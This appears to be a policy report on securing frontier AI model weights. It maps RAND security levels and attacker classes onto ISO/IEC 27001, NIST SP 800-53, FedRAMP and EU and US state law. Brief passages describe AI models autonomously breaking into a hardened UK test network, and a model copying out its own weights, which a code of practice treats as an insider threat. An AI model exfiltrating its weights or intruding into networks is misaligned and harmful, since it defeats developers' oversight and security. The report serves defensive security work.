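# Mapping frontier model weight security onto established information security standards

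## What model weights are and how security standards work

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers called model weights. The program, which engineers call the architecture, specifies which calculations the computer performs and in what order. Training adjusts the weights over weeks or months, using thousands of processors, until the model's outputs are good. The weights then contain whatever the model has learned. A model with one trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a wallet-sized drive.

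Developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, want to prevent the theft of their weights. Information security already has standards for protecting valuable data, but they were written for banks, government agencies and cloud services. Mapping weight security onto those standards means identifying, for each safeguard, what the standards already cover and what needs to be added.

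### Why a copy is enough

In a 2024 report, RAND, a nonprofit US research organization, singled out the weights because they are the product of a model's expensive inputs, which are computing power, training data, and improvements in method. The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival would have to pay for all of these inputs again to reproduce such weights.

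According to RAND, someone who steals a model's weights needs only two more things to use them: computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture. RAND estimated that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Many engineers know the architecture, and an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights. The developer's user accounts, monitoring and usage limits run on its own systems, so they don't apply to a stolen copy, and the developer can't recall that copy. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

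RAND does not dispute that the architecture, training data and source code also matter, but it concentrates on weights partly because they are more feasible to protect. An engineer can memorize an architecture, but nobody can memorize terabytes of weights. Most people who use a model also never need to read the full file, so defenders can restrict access to it.

### Where the copies are

Model weights are harder to guard because they can't stay locked in storage while in use. They are "merely files that must be decrypted and deployed in order to be used", according to OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, so there is a copy wherever the model runs.

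The first copies of the weights are in the training cluster, where processors hold them in memory and update them. The training software periodically saves a full copy, called a checkpoint, so that training can resume after a hardware failure. A checkpoint from the last days of training is nearly as valuable to a thief as the finished model. The final weights go into storage and are then copied to inference servers, which run the model to produce responses, often in several data centers.

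Researchers also load trained models onto their own machines to test or retrain them. After an incident in July 2026 involving the model-sharing company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then went through the workloads one by one. Frontier weights were evidently in use in many places besides the servers that run ChatGPT.

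Model weights may also be held on other companies' premises. A cloud partner may own the building and the machines on which a developer trains or serves its model. RAND lists five environments to protect: training, research, internal use, the public service, and "on-premises deployment", where a separate organization runs the model independently. OpenAI, writing about its deployments in partner countries, acknowledges that some advanced models may carry risks incompatible with certain environments.

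An attacker needs to steal only the least protected copy of a model's weights. RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways to bypass a security system, and it treats gathering all copies onto a few monitored systems as a precondition for most other protection. RAND's later guide, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, turns part of this into a numbered rule, MW.SSI-1, to keep weights on secure servers and off local devices.

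### Four documents

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly publish ISO/IEC 27001, whose current edition dates from 2022. It sets requirements for an information security management system, which is the process an organization uses to identify its risks, choose safeguards, check whether they work and fix those that don't. Companies of every size use the standard, often because their customers ask for it. To certify a company, an accredited certification body audits it and issues a certificate for a stated scope. The certificate is evidence that the company manages its risks systematically, but much weaker evidence that a given safeguard would stop a given thief.

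The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published the current revision of SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, in 2020 and last updated it in August 2025. The document is a catalogue of safeguards, grouped into 20 families that range from access control to supply chain risk. US federal information systems must use it, and NIST encourages private companies to use it too. NIST does not issue certificates of compliance with it. For each federal system, an official at the agency that runs it reviews the evidence and decides whether to authorize the system to operate.

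FedRAMP is the US government's scheme for vetting cloud services that federal agencies want to use. It dates to 2011, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). A cloud provider submits evidence of its security, and FedRAMP issues a FedRAMP Certification, which it long called an authorization. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, the name changed because far too many people took the old one to mean that the whole government had accepted the risk of using the service, when each agency still has to decide for itself. Providers can currently seek certification through Rev5, which builds on SP 800-53, or the newer 20x, which puts more emphasis on measurable evidence. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announces that applications for new Rev5 certifications end on June 11, 2027, so a mapping that relies on Rev5 will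 eventually become outdated.

SP 800-218A, which NIST published in 2024, is a profile that adapts NIST's Secure Software Development Framework to generative AI. The framework is a set of practices for producing software with fewer vulnerabilities, and the profile adds tasks and recommendations for organizations that build large general-purpose models, build products on them or buy those products. There is no certification, but a company can declare that it follows the practices, and a customer can write them into a contract. RAND places compliance with the parent framework at only the second of its five levels of protection, the one meant to stop professional but opportunistic attackers, which suggests that a development standard alone provides limited protection.

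### One safeguard in five terms

A control is a safeguard, such as requiring a second person's approval before anyone copies model weights out of storage. SP 800-53 lists this safeguard as AC-3(2), dual authorization. AC-3 is the base control, which requires a system to enforce its access rules. The (2) marks an enhancement, an addition that an organization cannot select without the base control.

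*AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, as reprinted by myctrl.tools, requires an organization to enforce dual authorization for certain privileged commands or other actions. The organization specifies which ones by filling in a blank, called an organization-defined parameter, and an assessor then judges the system against the completed control. A company that fills the blank with "deletion of customer accounts" can pass an assessment of AC-3(2) even if any single administrator can copy the weights. If it had written "any command that reads, copies or decrypts model weights", the assessor would have caught the problem.

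Most organizations start from a baseline, a ready-made selection of controls for a class of system, rather than choosing controls one at a time from such a large catalogue. NIST's companion volume, SP 800-53B, sets out separate security baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. None of them includes AC-3(2), so a developer that adopts even the high-impact baseline gets no general two-person rule unless it adds one.

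An overlay is a published set of such additions and settings for a special kind of system. NIST, which is developing overlays for AI, explains that the writer of an overlay can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance and fill in the blanks. An overlay for weights could include AC-3(2) and specify copying weights as the action that needs two approvals, so that each developer wouldn't have to make that choice alone. The SL5 draft, a proposed standard for defending against the most capable state attackers, is an overlay. Overlays of this kind are not binding by themselves, and NIST does not require organizations to use the ones it provides.

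A crosswalk is a table that shows how the controls in one document correspond to those in another. A row might pair AC-3(2) with a clause of ISO/IEC 27001, but the two are not necessarily equivalent.

### How to compare two controls

Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) point out that many published mappings do not explain their pairings. Their document, *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477), sets out NIST's method for making better ones. (They use "concept crosswalk" in a stricter sense, for a table that records only that two items are related.) One of the styles they describe borrows from set theory and allows five relationships. The table applies these relationships to a developer who needs the control "two people approve every export of weights" and already has some other measure in place.

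| Control already in place | Relationship to the control needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| No export of weights goes ahead without two people's approval | Equal | Nothing |
| Two people approve every export and every deletion of weights | Superset | Nothing |
| Two people approve exports of weights to outside companies | Subset | Exports inside the company |
| Two people approve everything that contractors do | Intersects with | Exports by employees |
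| Visitors sign a logbook | No relationship | Everything |

The method also requires a rationale, because the answer depends on whether the mapper compares the controls' wording (syntactic), their meaning (semantic) or the result of carrying them out (functional). Scarfone and colleagues give the example of two NIST frameworks with nearly the same sentence about managing credentials, except that one has "users" and the other has "individuals". The sentences intersect when compared by wording but are equal when compared by meaning, provided "users" and "individuals" refer to the same people.

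The functional comparison matters most for weight security, and it can distinguish controls that look alike. SP 800-53's second dual-authorization enhancement, CM-5(4), requires two qualified people to approve and implement changes to selected parts of a system (*CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* reprints it in full). Copying a file doesn't change the system it is copied from, so a company could apply CM-5(4) to every machine it owns and still let one person take the weights.

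Requirement 3.1.1e of SP 800-172, a NIST document on protecting sensitive government information in contractors' systems, calls for dual authorization for critical or sensitive operations. *NIST SP 800-172 3.1.1e*, a page by the consultancy The Art of Service, lists 33 controls in 17 other frameworks that the requirement "maps to". One is control 5.3 of ISO/IEC 27001, which requires an organization to assign conflicting duties to different people.

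A developer could hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and still let a storage administrator export the weights without anyone else's approval. If one team writes the software that serves the model and a different team releases it, an auditor could accept this as meeting 5.3, because the company has separated the duties it identified as conflicting. The company would still fail 3.1.1e, the two-person rule, if exporting weights counts as a sensitive operation, and it is hard to see what would count if that did not. Meeting 3.1.1e, however, is fair evidence towards 5.3, because requiring a second person's approval for each export is one way to separate duties. In the terms used by Scarfone and colleagues, the two-person rule "supports" the broader control as an "example of" how to achieve it.

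On a generous reading, separation of duties already amounts to two-person approval of weight exports, but only if the company has listed those exports among the duties it must divide. UpGuard's *AC-5*, a security vendor's guide to the similar control in SP 800-53, comes close to this reading when it says that one individual should not be able both to initiate and to approve a sensitive transaction. It also says that the organization begins by documenting which duties it must divide.

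None of this makes the consultancy's mapping wrong. The Art of Service reasonably describes evidence from the other frameworks as a "starting point". But if a spreadsheet lists the paired controls without that caveat, readers may assume they are equivalent. NIST publishes its own table between SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001 and warns, "Do not assume equivalency based solely on relationship tables". Chaining tables together increases the risk of error. If control A is a superset of B and B is a superset of C, then A covers C. But if A only overlaps with B, and B with C, A and C may have nothing in common.

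### Four kinds of gap

When a comparison shows that a standard does not provide something, the next step is to find out why, because who needs to fix the gap depends on its cause.

A **missing requirement** is a measure that none of the standard's controls requires, so someone has to write a requirement for it. For example, ISO/IEC 27001's reference controls include separation of duties, but none requires two people to approve the same action.

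An **unset value** is a gap in which a control covers the measure but leaves the decisive number or choice to the organization, as the blank in AC-3(2) does. FedRAMP created many more in its 2026 rules, which removed most of the values it used to prescribe for SP 800-53 controls and now expect cloud providers to define their own. The line between an unset value and a missing requirement is debatable, because SP 800-53 is so general that almost any measure can be filed under some control. A reasonable test is whether a competent reader who had never thought about model weights would have filled in the blank in a way that protects the weights.

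In a **missing means** gap, a standard can state the requirement, but no available product or proven method meets it. For example, RAND's fourth level of protection included confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a processor works on it, but only "when available". A manufacturer can close such a gap by shipping a product, without a change to any standard.

A **missing test** is the hardest gap to spot on paper, because the control may be present, complete and in operation, but nobody has an assessment procedure to show that it holds against the stated attacker. For example, SP 800-53 suggests rotating the people who give dual authorization, to make collusion harder. An assessor can inspect the rotation schedule and the approval log, but can't tell from them whether a foreign intelligence service could recruit both approvers or take over both their accounts at the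 same time.

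## Deciding what to protect and against which attacker

Whether two-person approval is enough to protect weights depends on who is trying to steal them, so a developer has to decide what it is protecting and from whom before comparing controls.

A hypothetical developer illustrates these choices. The weights of its one frontier model fill a 1 TB file. It trains the model at one site and runs it at several inference sites, which together send out 1 TB of responses a day. Of its 2,000 staff, 40 can read the weights. Because the inference sites' normal daily output is as large as the weights file, daily traffic totals alone might not reveal a slow theft.

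### Drawing the boundary

The developer needs to protect the final weights, the recent checkpoints and the encryption keys. A thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs only the key, and RAND's second level of protection requires developers to keep all keys in a key management system. The code that loads and serves the weights also needs protection, because an attacker who can alter it can make it send the weights elsewhere. The last asset is algorithmic know-how, meaning what the researchers have learned about building better models.

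The developer then has to draw the authorization boundary, the line around the systems that an assessor will examine. A simple test is whether someone with full control of a system could obtain the weights or give someone else permission to obtain them. The training cluster, checkpoint storage, inference servers and key management system clearly belong inside, while the payroll system can stay outside. The login system that determines who the 40 readers are, the tools that install software on the inference servers, and the computers the 40 readers use also belong inside.

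A boundary that is too narrow is dangerous. For example, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that covers only the public inference service leaves out the training site, where the newest checkpoints are. RAND's experts estimated that a criminal syndicate attacking an average technology company has a 40 to 60 percent chance of making progress through an additional, less secure copy of sensitive data, and that a leading state's intelligence service has a chance above 80 percent.

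Drawing the boundary too wide is expensive because the strictest measures would apply to 2,000 people, most of whom never touch the weights. RAND avoids this by listing measures for the weights separately from those for the rest of the network. The developer can likewise draw a strict inner boundary and a looser outer one, as long as it records which controls apply to each.

### Why know-how needs other measures

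The developer's researchers might find a way to train the next model with half the computing power, and the idea might fit into three sentences. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to its work on weights, calls this an algorithmic insight, meaning a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. It cites an estimate that such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

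Some security measures work because the weight file is large. If the developer caps the data leaving its training site at 10 GB a day, a thief needs 100 days to copy the 1 TB file through that connection, and the security team has that long to notice. Such measures do not protect the new training method, because an employee can explain it over the phone in a minute.

Know-how is also harder than weights to keep in one place. A developer can ban weights from laptops, but a training recipe may exist in code, in internal documents and in its inventors' heads. A thief can copy the code, steal the documents or get an inventor to discuss the recipe at a conference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore consider it extremely difficult, and possibly infeasible, to isolate insights completely.

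The researchers consulted 20 experts, mainly through a workshop in May 2025, and identified 44 ways to steal insights. Six of these were not on RAND's earlier list of ways to steal weights, including drawing information out of employees in conversation, looking over someone's shoulder, and exploiting what former employees know. The experts worried most about human sources. They also judged some attacks, such as using exposed passwords, feasible even for amateurs. These ratings are rough because the experts gave yes-or-no answers, which the researchers converted to a five-point scale. A high score may therefore reflect agreement among the experts more than a high chance of success.

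Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main proposed remedy is compartmentalization, dividing up the know-how so that few people hold much of it. They define five levels for insights, parallel to RAND's levels for weights. At the second level, researchers share sensitive work only with the teams that need it. The third adds formal compartments with lists of authorized people, and the fourth separates the compartments cryptographically. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and staff might live on site. This could slow research considerably, since good ideas often come from combining work in different areas.

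A developer can choose different security levels for its weights and its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second, because it expects attackers to go after the weights. A thief can run stolen weights immediately, whereas a stolen insight is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. It may then improve every model that person builds. A mapping should therefore give insights their own row and target level. The controls for insights will mostly concern people, documents and conversations. Protecting the weights also helps protect insights, since a stolen model can reveal some of the techniques behind it.

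### Five classes of attacker

RAND grades attackers by operational capacity (OC), meaning what they can bring to a single operation. The stated resources define each class, and the class names are only illustrations. Each class includes the capacities of all the classes below it.

| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
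| OC2: professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for an insider, access to sensitive resources |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, including specialists in spying and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, ability to intercept communications |
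| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The budgets rise unevenly from OC1 to OC5, by factors of 10, 100, 10 and 100, so an OC5 operation has 100 times the budget of an OC4 operation. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers only the few operations that matter most to the most capable states.

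Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection needed against the attacker class with the same number. An SL3 system can likely thwart crime syndicates and insiders, and an SL4 system can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. RAND words SL5 more cautiously, requiring only that someone "could plausibly" claim the system would thwart most top-priority operations. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 currently impossible and thought it would probably require help from the national security community.

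The single scale works least well for insiders. RAND puts them in the same class as crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, but it acknowledges that the measures only partly overlap. One of the developer's 40 readers has little money and perhaps no hacking skill, but already has the access that a syndicate would spend months trying to get. A developer could therefore defend well against OC3 outsiders and still be exposed to an OC3 insider.

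### How RAND made the levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, although its report's conclusion gives the number as 31. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Twelve came from government security work or the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organizations, and two specialized in insider threats. From these interviews and published sources, RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, or methods that help an attacker get closer to the weights. It included a vector if there was evidence of real use, if several experts reported secret uses, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely.

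The experts then helped score each vector for each class from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means at most a 20 percent chance of success, 5 means more than 80 percent, and each score in between covers a range of 20 percentage points. The table shows some of the scores RAND reports.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
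| Finding and exploiting a single zero-day (a flaw unknown to the vendor) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Direct access to many zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Side channels (leaked signals such as radio emissions) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Digital access to a network cut off from all others | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
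| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Social engineering barely distinguishes the classes, since even an amateur has a fair chance of success. Bribery separates OC2 from OC3, and a ready supply of zero-days separates OC3 from OC4. The ability to reach an isolated network is the clearest difference between OC4 and OC5. RAND states that eight vectors are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, although its table contains nine. Most of the nine involve physical access or people, such as placing an agent on the staff or storming the building, so a company that treats security as an IT problem could easily miss them.

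The scores assume an average technology company with SL1 protection, so they are a poor guide to how a well-defended developer would fare. An attack counts as successful if it only brings the thief closer to the weights. Each score describes one operation by the most capable actor in the class. If a vector has a 20 percent chance of working, five independent attempts have about a 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and a state that can run 100 such operations a year can keep trying.

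RAND used the scores to assign safeguards to levels. A safeguard against a vector generally belongs at the lowest level whose attacker class scores above 1 on that vector. OC3 scores 1 on side channels and OC4 scores 2, so protection against the simplest attacks on leaked emissions first appears at SL4. RAND then consulted the experts repeatedly and adjusted the lists, partly to add overlapping defenses. SL3 requires two independent security layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight.

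Some levels also refer to existing standards. SL3 includes the measures in SP 800-171, NIST's requirements for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' systems, and SL4 includes compliance with FedRAMP High. A cloud provider's compliance with FedRAMP High meets only one item on the SL4 list, so a crosswalk should not treat it as equivalent to SL4.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should be able to access the weights. Some insisted on the low tens, a limit the developer's 40 readers may already exceed, and others thought such a reduction was unnecessary or unworkable.

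Without better evidence, these levels are useful as a shared vocabulary and a checklist. RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. They are based on expert judgment, not on tests of which systems at each level withstood attack.

### What a "high" rating leaves open

US federal agencies start from the harm that a security failure would cause. FIPS 199, a NIST standard from 2004, requires them to rate separately the potential impact of losing a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The impact is low if the adverse effect would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. Under a companion standard, FIPS 200, the highest of the three ratings becomes the rating of the whole system and determines which baseline of SP 800-53 controls the agency starts from.

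The invented developer could apply the same method. A hostile group could use the stolen model, without any of the developer's restrictions, to plan an attack that kills people, so the impact of losing confidentiality is high. Tampering with the weights might rate moderate or high, and an outage moderate, but the system as a whole rates high either way.

Two security chiefs could both correctly call this system high-impact and still plan for different attackers, because the harm from a theft is the same whoever commits it. One plans for OC3 and concentrates on ransomware gangs, bribed employees and stolen passwords. The other plans for OC5 and also guards against agents who apply for jobs, signals leaking from the hardware and armed break-ins. RAND's experts gave OC3 at most a 20 percent chance of getting an agent hired, and OC5 more than 80 percent. The OC5 plan would take years longer and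 cost far more.

FIPS 199 rates potential harm without specifying an attacker, which is not really a mistake, since harm and threat are separate parts of a risk. SP 800-53 requires a risk assessment that identifies threats, and an agency can add controls in response. But the agency decides which threats to take seriously, so the standards in effect leave the attacker unspecified. A mapping should therefore have two entries for each asset, such as "impact: high" and "attacker: OC4". Some laws and company commitments help determine the attacker entry.

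### Other standards that grade the attacker

Some established standards have something like RAND's levels. RAND observes that general frameworks have moved away from predefined levels and towards letting each organization set its own requirements. But it names the ISA/IEC 62443 series, for industrial control systems such as those in factories and power stations, as an example of a narrower and more concrete approach. Both that series and the Common Criteria grade attackers, while SP 800-172 names a single attacker.

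ISA/IEC 62443 has four security levels above zero. The first protects against casual or accidental violations. The second covers deliberate attacks by people with simple means, few resources, generic skills and low motivation. The third covers attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and specialist skills, and the fourth covers attackers with the same means and skills but extended resources and high motivation. The series also distinguishes the level an owner is aiming for from the level its system has achieved, a distinction worth copying in any mapping of weight security.

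Its fourth level is also abbreviated SL4, but it differs from RAND's. The series gives no head counts or budgets, so "extended" resources could describe a ten-person crime syndicate or a thousand-person state operation. The requirements also address a different kind of harm. At the highest level, for example, a control system must support dual approval for actions that could seriously affect the industrial process. This requirement does not cover copying a file, and neither does CM-5(4), SP 800-53's dual-approval rule for system changes.

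The Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), a scheme for evaluating security products such as smart cards, are much more precise about attackers. An evaluator adds up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access to the product and equipment that an attack needs. An attack that takes more than six months scores 19 points for time, and one that needs experts in several fields scores 8 for expertise. Those two scores alone total 27, which exceeds the 25 points at which attack potential counts as "beyond high".

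The most demanding Common Criteria vulnerability analysis tests resistance only up to "high" attack potential. An OC4 operation, with 100 specialists and a year, can mount attacks beyond that limit. The evaluation also covers one product in a defined configuration, but a thief can target any part of the developer's organization, including its staff. A Common Criteria certificate is still good evidence of a component's security, such as that of the device that holds the encryption keys.

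SP 800-172 comes closest to RAND's concern. NIST wrote it to counter advanced persistent threats, meaning attackers with sophisticated expertise and significant resources who pursue a target over time. NIST assumes that such an attacker may get in, so SP 800-172 combines hard-to-penetrate design with measures to limit the damage and keep operating. Limiting the damage helps less with weights, because an attacker needs only one complete copy.

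NIST also treats the advanced persistent threat as a single class, which could include both an OC4 and an OC5 operation. CMMC, the US Defense Department's certification scheme for contractors, gives the best indication of where the SP 800-172 requirements fall on RAND's scale. Its Level 3 adds a selection of them to the requirements of SP 800-171, and RAND places CMMC Level 3 at SL3. A developer can reuse much of SP 800-172, but meeting it would not demonstrate SL4 or SL5.

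Grading attackers is already well established, but the older standards lack a top class for attackers with the resources of a state. They also lack a set of requirements for protecting a file against such attackers.

### When an AI system runs the attack

RAND assumes in its attacker classes that skill, people, time and money increase together. That assumption has become less reliable for digital attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures how well models carry out such attacks by using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into without human help.

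AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title took over the network in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and the models solved it the first time it was used.

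The change since the spring was large. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a weakly defended range with 32 steps that AISI estimated would take humans 20 hours. A newer version later completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and AISI reported that this version also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Zero Energy required more original work, with the models forming hypotheses about the hardened services, designing experiments and building their own tools.

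GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). RAND defines an OC1 attacker as someone with limited expertise, several days and $1,000, and SL1 as the level that should likely stop them. Those resources are enough for five median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. Few people would have expected such an attacker to find an unplanned route through a hardened network.

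This doesn't mean that amateurs now have OC4 capacity. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer can't do. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team to notice the intrusion and respond. Help Net Security lists further weaknesses, including a misconfigured router that gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The models had to recover an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, rather than smuggle out a terabyte of data. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre drew a similar conclusion, that the results do not show a model could evade a capable security team.

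The safeguards may be only a temporary barrier, because anyone can run an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its weights) without the developer's monitoring. In 2025 these models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in AISI's internal cyber tests. AISI found a narrower gap in 2026 but cautioned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps at the frontier.

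AI also can't give an amateur a state's legal cover, years of access to telephone networks or a team that can break into a building. The scores for digital attacks by OC1 and OC2 are the most in doubt. RAND marked seven of its vectors as liable to change very rapidly, including social engineering and several attacks specific to AI. It did not include finding and exploiting a single zero-day, but the Zero Energy result makes that vector's scores of 1 for OC1 and 2 for OC2 look out of date.

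The hypothetical developer can keep RAND's classes for now, but it should record when it chose its attacker and review the digital scores whenever models improve substantially. It might reasonably choose OC4 for its final weights and late checkpoints, because a leading state can run many such operations. It should also assume that attackers with much less funding will soon be able to attempt some of the same digital break-ins.

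## What laws and company commitments ask for

The hypothetical developer chose to defend its final weights against OC4, a standard operation by a leading state. No law on frontier AI would have required that choice. The laws mostly require a developer to write down how it protects its weights and then to do what it wrote, so two developers with very different levels of security can both comply.

### The EU code of practice

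The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A provider can meet these duties by following a code of practice, whose security provisions appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must meet the duties another way. The drafters assumed that the chapter would cover only 5 to 15 companies.

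Signatories commit to "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for their models and the physical infrastructure behind them. The commitment lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it, though even a less capable model can reveal know-how.

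Whether protection is adequate depends on the attacker, so the code requires each signatory to set a Security Goal that specifies the threat actors it intends to stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". The code does not name states, but a signatory would struggle to argue that no state is expected to try to steal frontier weights. It could still choose whether to plan for an ordinary state operation or a top-priority one. The code therefore lets each signatory decide how capable an attacker to defend against, although the signatory must take into account the current and expected capabilities of its models.

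The final text of the code doesn't require signatories to choose a RAND level either. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory has to write a Model Report that explains, among other things, how far its security measures align with international standards or other guidance, such as RAND's report on securing weights. A signatory may therefore write "SL4" in its Security Goal.

Under an appendix to the code, signatories keep a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights, and encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security. They decrypt the weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that doesn't retain data. At least every six months, they review which people and programs may access the weights. They run background checks on staff who might obtain access. The code also treats a model that copies out its own weights as an insider threat, so signatories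 run models in sandboxes, which are isolated environments.

Some items are looser. Signatories apply confidential computing "as appropriate", and they need outside security reviews only if their own expertise is inadequate. They can replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The appendix contains no two-person rule, so a signatory could adopt every listed measure and still let one authorized administrator export the weights, as long as copying them to an unmanaged device sets off an alert. However, a signatory's measures must also meet its Security Goal, and a developer that named OC4 in that goal would have trouble defending such an arrangement.

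The developer must give the EU's AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. The developer may redact the report only where national security law requires it. The report must include any available reports from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality obligations permit. If the model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, which can include the exfiltration of weights, the developer must send a first report within five days of learning of the model's involvement.

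### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law's main duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they approach ten topics, including cybersecurity practices for protecting "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

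The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adopted the same wording. "Internal or external parties" covers everyone from a careless contractor to a foreign intelligence service, so it doesn't help a security team decide how much protection to build. All three laws also require the framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, but none specifies a standard. One developer could probably comply by describing its use of ISO/IEC 27001, and another by describing its use of SP 800-53.

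These laws require a developer to follow the framework it publishes. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and failing to follow the framework counts as a violation. If the hypothetical developer promises that two people will approve every export of weights, and an administrator then exports them alone during an outage, the developer has broken its framework. A violation would be much harder to prove if the developer had promised only "appropriate access controls".

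The laws therefore give cautious lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises. But New York requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", and all three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer implements its framework. However, to protect their cybersecurity, developers may redact what they publish, so outsiders may see little of the relevant part. A developer can also weaken a promise by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

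New York's Department of Financial Services might use its rulemaking authority under the RAISE Act to clarify what an adequate description of weight security contains. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the amended law gives broad authority to the department, which has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives January 1, 2027 as the date the law takes effect, following amendments that the governor signed in March 2026.

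Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor sees unredacted documents, assesses the developer's internal controls in detail, and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework requirements. An audit could reveal that a developer has a written two-person rule but doesn't follow it, though it would not necessarily reveal that a rule the developer does follow is too weak. The law requires the auditor to have access to expertise in frontier model safety, which is different from expertise in preventing espionage.

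The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, and that private citizens cannot sue under it or under New York's. In California, too, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, but employees who suffer retaliation for whistleblowing can sue.

All three state laws may face a federal challenge. Davis Wright Tremaine describes an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard". A developer that bases its weight security only on the state laws could lose some of its legal reasons for maintaining that security.

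### Which weights, and which thefts

The word "unreleased" could describe either the model or its weights. The hypothetical developer's model may already serve millions of customers, even though nobody outside the company can download its weights. If the word refers to the weights, the duty to protect them lasts as long as they stay private, but if it refers to the model, the duty could end at launch.

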